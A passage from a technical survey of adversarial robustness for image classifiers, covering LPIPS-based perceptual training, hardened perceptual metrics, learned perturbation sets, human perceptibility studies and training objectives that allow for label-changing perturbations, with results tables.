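$$\text{LPIPS}(x, x') = \sum_{l}\sum_{j} w_{lj}\, \text{MSE}\big(\hat g_{lj}(x),\, \hat g_{lj}(x')\big), \qquad w_{lj} \ge 0 .$$

Here ĝ stands for the rescaled values of channel j in layer l, MSE is their mean squared difference over all positions, and w is the channel's weight.

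The rescaling removes differences in overall strength. Suppose two channels have the values 3 and 4 at some position, which rescale to 0.6 and 0.8. Doubling both values leaves the rescaled values unchanged, so the position adds nothing to the distance. Swapping them produces a squared difference of 0.08 at that position.

The weights come from human judgements. People looked at an image patch and two distorted versions, and chose the version closer to the original. Training adjusts the weights so that LPIPS assigns the smaller distance to the version people chose. Network features matched these judgements much better than older measures such as SSIM did, even when the network had learned its features without labels.

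### Keeping an attack within an LPIPS bound

Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020), in *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, used LPIPS to define a perturbation set. They wanted models to withstand every imperceptible change, and approximated the imperceptible set by all images within a fixed LPIPS distance of the original. They call this the neural perceptual threat model. Their version sets all the weights to 1 and takes the square root, which gives

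$$d(x, \tilde x) = \|\phi(x) - \phi(\tilde x)\|_2 \le \varepsilon ,$$

where φ(x) lists all the rescaled values, with each layer's values divided by the square root of its number of positions. The set is still defined by an L2 radius, but in the network's features instead of in pixels.

For a pixel norm, simple formulas give the best small step and the nearest point inside the ball. LPIPS has no such formulas, so Laidlaw and colleagues built two attacks that approximate them. The first, perceptual PGD, describes the features near the current image with a matrix J, which records how much each feature changes when each pixel changes slightly. If g is the gradient of the loss, the step that raises the loss most for a given LPIPS length points in the direction

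$$\delta \propto (J^\top J)^{-1} g .$$

If two directions of change raise the loss equally, but the second moves the features ten times as far, the best step goes 100 times as far along the first as along the second. The attack therefore favours changes that barely increase the distance. After each step, it moves any image outside the bound back inside.

The second attack, the Lagrangian perceptual attack (LPA), uses a penalty. It looks for an image that maximises

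$$L(f(\tilde x), y) - \lambda \max\{0,\; d(x, \tilde x) - \varepsilon\},$$

where L is the highest score of any wrong class minus the score of the right one. The penalty is zero inside the bound and grows with the distance outside it. The attack runs five rounds, starting with λ = 0.01 and multiplying λ by ten after each round that ends outside the bound. If the final image is still outside, the attack moves it back in.

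### Does LPIPS track what people notice?

To check the distance, Laidlaw and colleagues showed online participants a photograph and an altered copy, each for one second and separated by a short blank screen, and asked whether the images were the same. They collected about 14,000 answers on seven attacks, each at three strengths. When the two images were identical, participants called them different only 4.1% of the time.

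The features of AlexNet, an early image classifier, gave the best results. The average LPIPS distance of an attack's images correlated at 0.94 with the share of pairs that people called different. Even an untrained network did better than pixel L2.

This correlation compares averages for whole attacks, so it doesn't show how well LPIPS ranks individual images. How visible the changes are also depends on the attack, even at the same LPIPS bound. At a bound of 0.5, people noticed 9% of the changes made by perceptual PGD and 27% of those made by LPA. At a bound of 1, they noticed 25% and 45%. LPA also fools classifiers more often than perceptual PGD.

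### Perceptual adversarial training

Perceptual adversarial training is ordinary adversarial training with an LPIPS ball as the perturbation set. It uses a faster version of LPA that skips the final step of moving the image back inside the bound. The distance can be computed with a separate AlexNet or with the network being trained.

Laidlaw and colleagues tested the trained networks against L-infinity and L2 attacks, a spatial attack that warps the image, and a recolouring attack. On ImageNet-100 (a 100-class subset of ImageNet), they also used a JPEG compression attack. Perceptual training used none of these attacks. In the table, "all attacks" is the share of images on which a network withstands every attack, and "unseen attacks" is its average accuracy against the attacks not used in its training.

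| Dataset and training | Unaltered images | All attacks | Unseen attacks | LPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 94.8% | 0.0% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| CIFAR-10, L-infinity | 86.8% | 1.0% | 19.6% | 0.0% |
| CIFAR-10, L2 | 85.0% | 4.0% | 25.3% | 0.3% |
| CIFAR-10, perceptual, own features | 82.4% | 21.9% | 45.6% | 2.1% |
| CIFAR-10, perceptual, AlexNet | 71.6% | 27.8% | 48.5% | 9.8% |
| ImageNet-100, ordinary | 89.1% | 0.0% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
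| ImageNet-100, L-infinity | 81.7% | 0.5% | 11.3% | 0.0% |
| ImageNet-100, L2 | 75.3% | 12.3% | 31.5% | 0.5% |
| ImageNet-100, perceptual, own features | 72.6% | 32.5% | 46.4% | 2.4% |
| ImageNet-100, perceptual, AlexNet | 75.7% | 25.5% | 44.7% | 1.6% |

Perceptual training gave at least twice the accuracy against all attacks that training with either norm did. On CIFAR-10, it also slightly beat a network trained on all four attacks, which reached 21.4%. This is probably because LPIPS assigns similar distances to warping, recolouring and noise that are about equally noticeable, while their pixel distances differ widely. One LPIPS radius can therefore cover several kinds of change that would require a very large pixel ball.

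Perceptual training lowered accuracy on unaltered images by 12 to 23 points on CIFAR-10 and 13 to 17 points on ImageNet-100, compared with ordinary training. L-infinity training lowered it by only about 8 points on each dataset. On ImageNet-100, though, the AlexNet version of perceptual training was as accurate as L2 training and twice as robust to the full list of attacks. Perceptual training also protected less well against L-infinity attacks on CIFAR-10, with about 30% accuracy under attack, compared with 49% after L-infinity training.

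A learned perceptual distance still requires choosing a radius, and the results depend heavily on that choice. When Laidlaw and colleagues reduced the radius from 0.5 to 0.4 for a CIFAR-10 network that used its own features to measure distance, accuracy against all attacks fell from 21.9% to 4.9%. Even with a radius of 0.5, the average test attack was at a distance of 0.88, outside the perturbation set used in training.

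Perceptual training clearly reduces the first part of the mismatch, the harmless changes that a norm ball leaves out. There is much less evidence about the second part, the changes inside the perturbation set that alter an image's class. Laidlaw and colleagues asked people whether images differed but not what the images showed, so we don't know how many images within the LPIPS bound had changed class.

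LPIPS may assign too small a distance to changes in small objects because it averages over positions, a problem it shares with pixel L2. The AlexNet version uses five layers whose values are never negative, so the squared difference at one position in a layer is at most 2. An edit that affects 2% of the positions in every layer therefore has a distance of at most √(5 × 0.02 × 2), or about 0.45. Such an edit could replace one object with another and stay inside a ball of radius 0.5. In practice the distance would be larger, because a position in a deep layer responds to a wide area of the image, but a smaller object would still tend to contribute less to the average.

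### The circularity objection

LPIPS is computed by a neural network, and neural networks can respond wrongly to small changes, which is the problem adversarial robustness studies. The distance can therefore be too large for two images that look the same, which leaves harmless changes out of the perturbation set, or too small for two that look different, which lets important changes in.

The feature-matching experiment by Engstrom and colleagues, described earlier, produced both errors with a single image. The altered photograph was far from the original in an ordinary network's features, though it still resembled it, and close to an unrelated photograph. But the experiment matched only the last layer before the class scores. LPIPS also compares early layers, which stay closer to the pixels and should make such a match harder.

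In *LipSim*, Ghazanfari, Araujo and colleagues (2023) attacked DreamSim, a newer distance that combines the features of three large networks. For each of 500 ImageNet photographs, they looked for a change of L2 size 1 that moved the features as far as possible. In a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, a change of that size typically alters each colour value by less than one step on the usual 0-to-255 scale. The DreamSim distance between a photograph and its altered copy was on average about 0.6, which they also found between pictures of quite different things.

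Harmless edits can distort a learned perceptual distance even without an attacker. Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations*, studied the features of six general-purpose image models from the CLIP and DINOv2 families. JPEG compression, changes in brightness and contrast, and several kinds of blur often changed the features considerably. Liu and colleagues did not test perceptual distances, but a distance built on these features would probably be too sensitive to the same edits. According to earlier work that Ghazanfari and colleagues cite, shifting an image by one pixel can also disturb LPIPS.

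The circularity is worse when a network supplies its own distance during training. Read literally, the training objective rewards the network for making its features more sensitive, since this shrinks the set of images it has to classify correctly. Laidlaw and colleagues avoided this problem in their tests by measuring the LPIPS bound with AlexNet, and the networks still gained robustness to attacks that don't involve LPIPS. The objection therefore doesn't rule out perceptual training, but it does undermine any claim that an LPIPS ball is the set of imperceptible perturbations.

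### Making the distance itself robust

Several groups have tried to harden the distance. E-LPIPS averages over random transformations of the images, and R-LPIPS applies adversarial training to LPIPS. Ghazanfari and colleagues went further and proved a limit on how much their distance, LipSim, can change. They trained a network to imitate DreamSim's features while restricting every layer so that the features f(x) never move further than the pixels do in L2. The features always have length 1, and the distance is one minus the cosine of the angle between them. It follows that

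$$|d(x, x') - d(x+\delta, x')| \le \|\delta\|_2 .$$

They also proved how much an attacker must change a reference image x to reverse a comparison between two other images, x₀ and x₁. The comparison is safe against any change smaller than

$$\frac{|d(x, x_0) - d(x, x_1)|}{\|f(x_0) - f(x_1)\|_2} .$$

For example, if the two distances are 0.3 and 0.5 and the features of x₀ and x₁ are 0.8 apart, the safe radius is 0.25.

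Ghazanfari and colleagues tested LipSim on NIGHTS, a dataset in which people chose which of two synthetic images was more like a reference. One version agreed with people 82.9% of the time. It provably made the right choice on 66.4% of comparisons under any perturbation within an L2 radius of 36/255, and on 23.5% within 108/255. Both radii are small, since 108/255 is only about 0.42.

In *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics*, Croce, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025) got much better results by adversarially training CLIP on ImageNet at L-infinity radius 4/255 and measuring distances in its features. They compared several distances on NIGHTS, whose images differ in pose, colour, shape and number of objects, and on BAPPS, the dataset of distorted patches behind LPIPS. The table shows how often each distance agreed with people's choices, where guessing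 would agree half the time.

| Distance | NIGHTS | NIGHTS, L-infinity attack (4/255) | NIGHTS, L2 attack (size 3) | BAPPS | BAPPS, L-infinity attack (4/255) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DreamSim | 96.2% | 0.5% | 0.9% | 73.1% | 0.0% |
| R-LPIPS | 71.6% | 16.2% | 26.9% | 72.8% | 7.0% |
| LipSim | 85.1% | 32.8% | 53.1% | 73.1% | 7.0% |
| Ordinary CLIP | 87.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 68.2% | 0.0% |
| Robust CLIP | 92.3% | 81.9% | 78.5% | 74.1% | 26.8% |
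| Robust CLIP, fitted to NIGHTS | 95.0% | 87.2% | 84.5% | 74.7% | 29.2% |

Adversarial training usually lowers accuracy on unaltered images, but here it raised agreement with people by about 5 points on NIGHTS and 6 on BAPPS. Croce and colleagues suggest that the training suppresses features without visible meaning, which fits the earlier evidence that robust networks have more human-like features. On BAPPS, an attacker can still push even the best distance's agreement with people well below chance.

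In a second test, an attacker tried to pass off unsafe pictures as harmless. A filter gave each new picture the label of the nearest of 1,500 stored ones. With DreamSim, it recognised 95.6% of pornographic pictures, but only 5.4% after invisible changes of up to 8/255. With a version of robust CLIP trained without class labels, it recognised 92.2% before the changes and 75.0% after.

Both hardened distances still rely on norm balls. LipSim's proof limits how much the distance can change for a given L2 change in pixels, and robust CLIP learns to ignore changes within an L-infinity ball. Both distances are therefore less likely to overreact to tiny changes, so a perceptual set built on them is less likely to leave out harmless ones. They help less with small changes that matter. Erasing the faint bird from the foggy thumbnail described earlier is a change of L2 size 0.35. The limit that keeps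 LipSim from overreacting also means that its distance between the two pictures is at most 0.35²/2, or about 0.06 on a scale that runs up to 2, so it has to treat them as nearly identical.

This may rarely matter at a radius of 4/255 on photographs. But Ghazanfari et al. and Croce et al. used their distances to compare and retrieve images, so their results don't show whether training a classifier on a ball defined by a hardened perceptual distance would work better than training it with LPIPS.

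### Learning the set from real variation

Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Learning perturbation sets for robust machine learning*, started from examples of harmless change instead of a distance. Their method needs pairs of images in which one is a changed version of the other, such as the same scene under two lights. A generator network g learns to produce the changed version from the original x and a list of numbers z that describes the change. The perturbation set is then

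$$S(x) = \{\, g(z, x) : \|z\|_2 \le \varepsilon \,\}.$$

An attacker can search this set by running PGD on z instead of on the pixels. Wong and Kolter trained the generator as part of a conditional variational autoencoder, which learns to represent each change as a code z and to keep the codes for real changes near the centre of the ball.

Researchers learned a perturbation set on CIFAR-10 from 12 kinds of corruption, including fog, blur and pixelation, and then trained classifiers on it. A ball of radius 3.9 contains the codes of half the real corruptions, and a ball of radius 10.2 contains three quarters.

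| Training | Unaltered images | Three new corruptions | Worst case, radius 3.9 | Worst case, radius 10.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.2% | 68.1% | 17.8% | 10.1% |
| L-infinity | 89.7% | 80.3% | 50.7% | 23.6% |
| On the corrupted images themselves | 90.6% | 85.0% | 37.2% | 17.8% |
| Adversarial, on the learned set | 94.6% | 89.9% | 66.1% | 55.6% |

The worst-case columns favour the last network, because the attacks come from the set it trained on. The three new corruptions are a fairer test, and the last network did best on those too, while losing less than a point on unaltered images. In a second experiment, the network labelled the materials in 1,000 scenes, each photographed under 25 lights. Compared with training on the photographs directly, adversarial training on the learned set raised worst-case accuracy from 27.1% to 35.4%, but lowered accuracy under the real lights from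 45.2% to 41.7%.

Learned sets address the omission of harmless changes more directly than LPIPS does, but only for the kinds of change that someone has collected and judged harmless. Wong and Kolter check whether a set contains a close match for each real change and how probable the real changes are under the model. The set of all possible images would pass the first check perfectly. The second check penalises sets that spread too widely, but a set that scores well could still contain a few label-changing images, and an attacker would look for those.

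### Asking people directly

Human ratings avoid the circularity, and *SCOOTER* provides a procedure for collecting them. In its main study, 346 people rated images made by six attacks that have no pixel-norm limit. Three of the attacks change colours, and three use diffusion models, a type of image generator. Participants first had to pass a colour-blindness test and show that they understood the task. Each then rated 50 real photographs, 50 altered ones and six images included to check attention, on a scale from −2 for "definitely modified" to +2 for "definitely real". They did not have to compare altered images with their originals.

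SCOOTER uses an equivalence test, which an attack passes only if the data show that the average ratings of real and altered images are within 0.2 points of each other. Finding no significant difference wouldn't be enough to show that the images look the same, because the study may be too small to detect one.

All six attacks failed by a wide margin. The least noticeable averaged −0.52, compared with 0.59 for the real photographs in the same experiment, and fooled the target network on 8% of images. The most noticeable averaged −1.69, compared with 1.03 for the real photographs in its experiment, and fooled the network on 92%. The target was a ResNet-50 trained at L-infinity radius 4/255, so the attacks may have needed larger changes than they would against an ordinary network.

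SCOOTER also compared people's ratings with 15 automatic scores that compare an altered image with its original. The score that agreed best with people rarely had a rank correlation above 0.3 with their ratings, and the correlation was close to zero for three of the six attacks. Laidlaw and colleagues found a far higher correlation of 0.94 for LPIPS, but they compared averages across attacks of different strengths, with both images on view, while SCOOTER compared individual images from the same attack. SCOOTER's weaker correlations are more relevant to perturbation sets, which have to include or exclude individual images.

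SCOOTER can detect when a supposedly imperceptible set is too large by testing whether people recognise its images as altered. It doesn't measure whether the set is too large to preserve labels, since a visibly altered image may keep its class.

Human ratings are also too expensive for training, at about £215 for each attack. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that accepts images, could rate the same attack for less than $5. It flagged about 89% to 95% of the altered images from four attacks, but only 61% and 29% from the other two. One of those two was the attack that people found hardest to notice, where a cheap check would have been most useful.

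## Can the training objective allow for the mismatch?

A learned perceptual distance changes which images belong to the perturbation set. Other methods keep a simple distance, such as L-infinity, and change how the model should behave on inputs in the set. *Fundamental questions on robustness and accuracy for classical and quantum learning algorithms* (2026) describes the goal as robustness to irrelevant perturbations and non-robustness to relevant ones. Training for this requires the true labels of perturbed inputs, which ordinary training data do not contain. The methods differ mainly in what they use in place of those labels.

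### Matching the true probabilities

In *Robustness and Accuracy Could Be Reconcilable by (Proper) Definition*, Pang, Lin and colleagues (2022) consider images with uncertain labels. Suppose 90% of people would call an image x a cat, but only 60% would say the same of a perturbed version x′. Let p stand for these true label probabilities and p̂ for the model's. Ordinary adversarial training then amounts to minimising

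$$R_{\text{old}} = \mathbb{E}_x\left[\max_{x' \in S(x)} \mathrm{KL}\big(p(\cdot \mid x)\,\big\|\,\hat p(\cdot \mid x')\big)\right],$$

and Pang and colleagues propose minimising

$$R_{\text{new}} = \mathbb{E}_x\left[\max_{x' \in S(x)} \mathrm{KL}\big(p(\cdot \mid x')\,\big\|\,\hat p(\cdot \mid x')\big)\right].$$

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are equal and grows as they differ more. The objectives differ only in that the first uses the true probabilities at x and the second uses those at x′. The old objective penalises a model that correctly gives x′ a 60% probability of being a cat, because the target is the 90% probability at x. Under the new objective, a model that always outputs the true probabilities has no error. Pang and colleagues call the new objective the self-consistent robust error, or SCORE.

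Minimising SCORE directly requires knowing how the true probabilities change as the pixels change. Pang and colleagues tried to estimate this with generative models, but the estimates were too noisy. They therefore replaced KL with a distance D that obeys the triangle inequality, meaning that a detour is never shorter than the direct route. With both errors measured by D, they prove that

$$|R_{\text{old}} - C| \;\le\; R_{\text{new}} \;\le\; R_{\text{old}} + C, \qquad C = \mathbb{E}_x\left[\max_{x' \in S(x)} D\big(p(\cdot \mid x),\, p(\cdot \mid x')\big)\right].$$

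The constant C measures how much the true probabilities change within the perturbation set and does not depend on the model. Reducing the old error lowers the upper bound on the new error. But because of the lower bound, the new error can reach zero only if the old error equals C.

In the cat example, let x′ be the only perturbed version and let D be the difference in the probability of "cat", so C is 0.3.

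| Model's probability of "cat" at x′ | Old error | New error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| 0.6 | 0.3 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 0.3 |

Both errors fall as the model's probability rises from 0.3 to 0.6. Above 0.6, the old error keeps falling while the new one rises. Pang and colleagues saw the same reversal in a one-dimensional simulation. They suggest that it helps explain why networks often become less robust on test images when adversarial training goes on too long. Nobody can calculate C exactly for real photographs, so the theory doesn't show when to stop training.

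Plain distances worked poorly as training losses, so the final method uses squared error in the old objective. TRADES is a common variant of adversarial training that penalises differences between a model's outputs on original and perturbed images. Using squared error in TRADES raised a small CIFAR-10 network's accuracy from 81.5% to 83.8% on unaltered images and from 49.1% to 49.6% under AutoAttack at 8/255. A larger network trained with a million generated images improved from 86.0% to 88.1% on unaltered images and from 60.7% to 61.5% under AutoAttack. The gains are useful, especially on unaltered images, but the training targets still come from the original image.

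The method also assumes that the most probable label is the same throughout the ball, which is why Pang and colleagues keep the standard robustness test. Their approximation therefore allows for changes in how certain a label is, but not for changes of class. If a model reduces the old error to zero, the two bounds imply that its new error equals C, which is large when balls contain clear images of other classes. The exact objective would handle those images correctly, but it needs the true probabilities, which the approximation was designed to avoid using.

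*Label Noise in Adversarial Training* (2021) shows that perturbing an image and keeping its label adds label noise whenever the perturbation changes the true label probabilities. In the cat example, labels copied from x to x′ would be wrong at least 30% of the time. *On the Existence of Consistent Adversarial Attacks in High-Dimensional Linear Classification* (2025) defines a consistent robust error, which counts only perturbations that preserve the true label. Calculating it requires the true labelling rule, which can be known in a mathematical model but not for photographs.

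### Giving each example its own radius

*Revisiting Adversarial Risk* (2018) proves that accuracy and robustness do not trade off when some classifier with the best possible accuracy has a decision boundary further from the data than the perturbation radius. A few borderline images can make the largest radius that meets this condition very small, so several methods choose a separate radius for each example.

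The simplest choice is to set each example's perturbation radius from distances within the dataset. *On the (Un-)Avoidability of Adversarial Examples* uses the distance to the nearest training example with a different label, multiplied by a constant c. If c is at most 1/2, balls around examples of different classes never overlap. The paper proves that a classifier that copies the label of the nearest training example still approaches perfect accuracy as the dataset grows when points from these balls are added to the training data, provided each input has only one possible label.

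This estimate would be too large for the usual image datasets. With c = 1/2, every MNIST digit would get an L-infinity radius of about 0.37 or more, but about a quarter of the handmade digits changed class at 0.3. On CIFAR-10, every radius would be at least 27/255, more than three times the standard radius.

*Instance adaptive adversarial training* (Balaji, Goldstein and Hoffman, 2019) uses the network to set the radii. After a warm-up period with one shared radius, the algorithm attacks each training image at slightly more than its current radius. If the network still gives the right label, the radius grows. Otherwise the algorithm attacks at the current radius, and if the network fails there too, the radius shrinks.

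On CIFAR-10, this raised a small network's accuracy on unaltered images from 83.2% to 87.3%, while its accuracy under a 1,000-step PGD attack at 8/255 fell from 42.4% to 41.2%. The next table shows results for a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, compared with training at a fixed radius of 16/255. The attacks targeted a randomly chosen wrong class, which is harder for an attacker than causing any error, so the scores are not comparable with AutoAttack results.

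| Training | Unaltered | 4/255 | 8/255 | 12/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed radius | 51.0% | 50.9% | 49.1% | 44.7% | 35.8% |
| Separate radii | 62.7% | 61.5% | 54.6% | 39.9% | 22.7% |

Using separate radii raises accuracy by more than 10 points on unaltered images and at 4/255, but lowers it by 13 points at 16/255. Without human labels, we can't tell how much of that drop comes from the model responding correctly to images whose class had changed.

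A successful attack shows only that the network's answer changed, so the algorithm shrinks the radius whether the image has changed class or the network has made an ordinary mistake. The algorithm also makes the opposite error when a network ignores what defines the class. An MNIST network that filters out faint strokes would resist attacks at 0.3, so the radius would grow even though people could see a new digit. Balaji and colleagues report that images with small radii often look ambiguous and turn into another class at 16/255. This is encouraging, but they judged it from examples rather than a human study.

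Ding, Sharma and colleagues (2018), in *MMA Training*, also rely on the network's own borders. For each correctly classified example, they look for the smallest perturbation that causes an error. Its size is the margin, written d(x, y). Training then minimises

$$\sum_{\text{correct}} \max\{0,\; d_{\max} - d(x_i, y_i)\} \;+\; \beta \sum_{\text{wrong}} J(x_j, y_j),$$

where J is an ordinary classification loss and β sets its weight. To estimate the margin, the algorithm runs PGD and then searches along the direction it found for the point where the answer changes. Ding and colleagues prove that reducing the loss at the nearest such point moves the border away from the example. Training stops pushing once the margin reaches d_max.

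They report that this matches the best networks trained at carefully chosen fixed radii on MNIST and CIFAR-10. However, the objective rewards moving every border out to the same d_max, even where the true class changes sooner. Only nearby training examples of another class prevent this, and a redrawn digit has none beside it. Both methods also keep a ball around each image, so they can correct the ball's size but not its shape.

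### Regions that follow the classes

Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri (2021), in *Consistent Non-Parametric Methods for Maximizing Robustness*, replace the ball with a region that depends on where the other class lies. For an input x, the region is

$$V(x) = \{x' : \|x' - x\| < \mathrm{dist}(x',\, \text{the other class})\}.$$

It contains every point that is closer to x than to any input of the other class. (Inputs that are equally likely to belong to either class count as part of the other class here.)

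For example, suppose inputs lie on a line, where class "no" covers 0 to 1 and 4.2 to 5, and class "yes" covers 3 to 4. For x = 4, the region runs from 2.5 to 4.1. It extends 1.5 to the left, where the other class is far away, but only 0.1 to the right. Balls of equal radius around 4 and 4.2 would overlap if the radius were larger than 0.1.

The ideal classifier in this framework gives each input the label of the nearest class. If x′ lies in the region of a "yes" example, its nearest class is "yes", so the classifier labels the whole region "yes". Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri prove that robustness on these regions requires no loss of accuracy. They also prove that no classifier with the same accuracy can be robust on strictly larger regions around every example.

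The regions never reach the other class, but they can still leave out harmless changes because ordinary distance determines which points count as close. In the earlier two-dimensional task, the label is the sign of the first coordinate. If the data cover the whole plane, the region of (0.3, 0) is bounded by a parabola that opens to the right. The region excludes the label-changing point (−0.01, 0), but it also excludes the harmless point (0.3, 0.8), which is 0.8 from the example and 0.3 from the other class.

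Their consistency result gives conditions under which a learner approaches the ideal classifier. For any κ below 1, a smaller version of each region contains only the points whose distance from x is less than κ times their distance from the other class. A learner is neighbourhood consistent if, for every such κ and every data distribution, its robust accuracy on these smaller regions converges to the best possible ordinary accuracy as the amount of training data grows.

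The k-nearest-neighbour rule, which takes a vote among the k training examples closest to an input, is one learner with this property. For ordinary accuracy, k has to grow with the number of examples n while k/n shrinks to zero. For neighbourhood consistency, k also has to grow faster than log n, because the vote has to be right everywhere in a region, not just at a typical test point. Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri show that slower growth fails even when the inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the probability of "yes" at x is x.

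Kernel classifiers, which give closer training examples more weight, are also neighbourhood consistent under certain conditions. Histogram classifiers, which divide the space into cells and take a vote in each, are not, because some cells never contain data. In a test on synthetic circles with 20% wrong labels, a kernel classifier that met the conditions approached the maximum robust accuracy of 80% for κ = 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5. One that violated them had good ordinary accuracy but became less robust as κ grew.

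Computing the regions requires knowing where each class lies, which Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri acknowledge is impossible in practice. The regions also share the weakness of the classifier in the proof by Yang and colleagues. If the classes include only MNIST-style digits, the region around a 3 can contain a version of that 3 that someone has redrawn as a 5.

*Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality* (2025) takes a similar approach, using a measure that depends on a perturbation's direction as well as its size. The ideal form of this measure assigns every perturbation that changes the true class a value above 1, so a classifier that is always right is robust at threshold 1. The ideal measure depends on the true division into classes, which a practical version would have to estimate. The paper computes the ideal measure on a grid for a two-dimensional example.

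### Steering predictions inside a larger ball

In *Scaling Adversarial Training to Large Perturbation Bounds*, Addepalli, Jain and colleagues (2022) keep the L-infinity ball but double its CIFAR-10 radius to 16/255. They chose this radius because it allows both harmless perturbations and some that partly change what an image shows. In their example, a frog begins to look like a deer, but ordinary adversarial training would still label it "frog".

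Simply training at the larger radius works badly. Standard PGD training at 16/255 instead of 8/255 lowered a small network's accuracy on unaltered images from 81.1% to 64.9%. For AWP, a version of TRADES that also perturbs the network's weights during training, accuracy fell from 80.5% to 71.6%. Training with AWP at 16/255 also made the network less robust than training at 8/255, even against attacks at 16/255.

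Addepalli and colleagues would ideally require the model to predict the original label when people still see the original class and the new label when they see another class. They would require nothing when the image has no label. Since people can't label images during training, the method builds two kinds of perturbation, one that should usually preserve the class people see and one that should usually change it. Training starts with small perturbations and an ordinary robust training method, then alternates between the two kinds once the radius passes 12/255.

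For label-changing perturbations, it runs PGD on the network at a radius of at least 16/255. Attacks on robust networks tend to produce features of other classes, so Addepalli and colleagues use the network's answer to this strongly perturbed image as a stand-in for human judgement. They then shrink the perturbation to the current radius and train the network's output towards

$$\alpha\, f(x) + (1-\alpha)\, f(x + \hat\delta),$$

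where f(x) is the network's output for the original image and f(x + δ̂) is its output for the strongly perturbed one. Suppose the network gives "frog" a probability of 0.8 on the original and 0.2 on the strongly perturbed image. With α = 0.75, the target is 0.65, so the network can become less certain without having to switch to "deer".

For label-preserving perturbations, the attack maximises the classification loss minus a multiple of the LPIPS distance from the original. This favours images that fool the network but look similar to the original. Training then requires the network's output for these images to stay close to its output for the original. The standard AlexNet version of LPIPS, which Laidlaw and colleagues used in perceptual training, did not distinguish label-changing from label-preserving images here. Addepalli and colleagues therefore compute LPIPS with a running average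 of the network they are training.

The last column of the table gives accuracy under two attacks that use only a network's outputs, not its gradients. Addepalli and colleagues chose these attacks because they tend not to change the class a person sees.

| Network and training | Unaltered | AutoAttack, 8/255 | Output-only attacks, 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, AWP | 80.5% | 49.9% | 27.2% |
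| ResNet-18, new method | 80.2% | 50.9% | 29.6% |
| WideResNet-34-10, AWP | 85.4% | 56.2% | 30.9% |
| WideResNet-34-10, new method | 85.3% | 58.0% | 35.3% |

The method improves robustness at both radii with almost no loss of accuracy on unaltered images. Treating the two kinds of perturbation differently explains part of this. When Addepalli and colleagues trained the smaller network without the LPIPS term or the mixed target, its accuracy on unaltered images fell from 80.2% to 77.2%. AWP trained at 16/255 reaches only 71.6%, so other parts of the recipe, such as the gradual increase in radius, probably matter at least as much.

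Removing those two components raised accuracy under a strong gradient attack at 16/255 from 22.7% to 24.9%. The full method may sacrifice some real robustness, or its networks may correctly change their predictions on some images that have changed class. The standard score cannot distinguish these explanations, and Addepalli and colleagues did not test the networks against human labels. They did find that low-contrast images, like the faint bird in the foggy thumbnail, change class at smaller radii, and that their method's advantage over AWP is greatest on high-contrast images. This suggests that the gains come mainly from perturbations that preserve the label.

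The main weakness is that the method uses the network's own predictions in place of the oracle. If the network already ignores a feature that defines the class, its prediction for the strongly perturbed image stays the same, and so does the training target. The method also treats perturbations up to 12/255 as harmless, although Bartoldson and colleagues later found attacked images at 8/255 that people assigned to another class.

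### Extra classes for perturbed images

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *New Paradigm of Adversarial Training*, also question whether a perturbed image should have the same training label as the original. They compared four kinds of adversarial training on CIFAR-10 and found that up to 40% of attacked images fooled all the trained networks. They took this as evidence that requiring the same label is too strict. Their method adds a dummy class for each real one, such as "perturbed cat" for "cat", and lets the network put difficult attacked images there. At test time, "perturbed cat" counts as "cat".

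This relaxes the network's internal task, but the final answer still has to be the original label. If the perturbation has turned the cat into a dog, "perturbed cat" is as wrong as "cat". The 40% is also weak evidence that labels change, because people did not judge the images. Bartoldson and colleagues found that only about 7% of attacked test images were invalid, even though they attacked a stronger network, and attacks on stronger networks are more likely to mislead people.

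The reported robustness was also too high. In *Dummy-Aware Weighted Attack (DAWA)*, Yu, Feng and colleagues (2026) tested a leading defence of this type on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 with an attack that takes the dummy classes into account. The defence's robust accuracy fell from 58.61% under AutoAttack to 29.52% under the new attack.

### Training on images that people have relabelled

The most direct solution is to ask people what the perturbed images show. Ten people had labelled the 500 automatically generated invariance examples, and Rauter and colleagues tried to repair their norm-trained MNIST network with these images, using the most common label for each.

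The researchers trained on these images in two ways. In sequential training, they trained a finished network further on the invariance examples alone. In joint training, they started from an ordinary network and trained it in every round on the 500 images and new PGD examples. The last two columns of the table are each based on 100 test images, and the invariance examples among them are the handmade ones.

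| Training | Unaltered digits | Sensitivity examples | Invariance examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99.9% | 0.0% | 80.0% |
| Norm-based | 96.2% | 88.9% | 57.9% |
| Norm-based, then generated labels | 92.0% | 17.4% | 28.0% |
| Norm-based, then human labels | 99.0% | 52.1% | 67.0% |
| Joint, human labels | 96.0% | 79.0% | 71.0% |

Joint training recovered 13 of the 22 points that norm-based training had lost on invariance examples, but it lost 10 points on sensitivity examples. The jointly trained network is the best of these networks if between 43% and 90% of the adversarial examples it receives are invariance examples. Outside that range, norm-based or ordinary training does better.

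The results fluctuated during joint training. After 923 rounds the network reached 87% on sensitivity examples and 76% on invariance examples, nearly matching the better of the two simple networks on each. These figures are probably optimistic, because the stopping point was chosen using the test images.

An ordinary network trained further on images with generated labels fell to 7.9% accuracy on unaltered digits, which is no better than guessing. Rauter and colleagues describe the generated label as that of the starting digit. That label is wrong whenever the attack succeeds, and the target digit's label would be wrong whenever it fails, so only a person looking at the image can tell which is right.

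This makes an earlier result harder to interpret. Ovalle, Czyzycki and Hsieh (2022), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness to Sensitivity and Invariance Attacks with Deep Metric Learning*, generated one invariance example for every MNIST digit and added a loss that pulls the features of matching images together and pushes other classes away. Accuracy on invariance examples rose from 85.7% to 87.8%, and accuracy under a one-step sensitivity attack barely changed. But they call the results preliminary and mention no human check of the labels, and labelling errors could easily account for a gain of two points.

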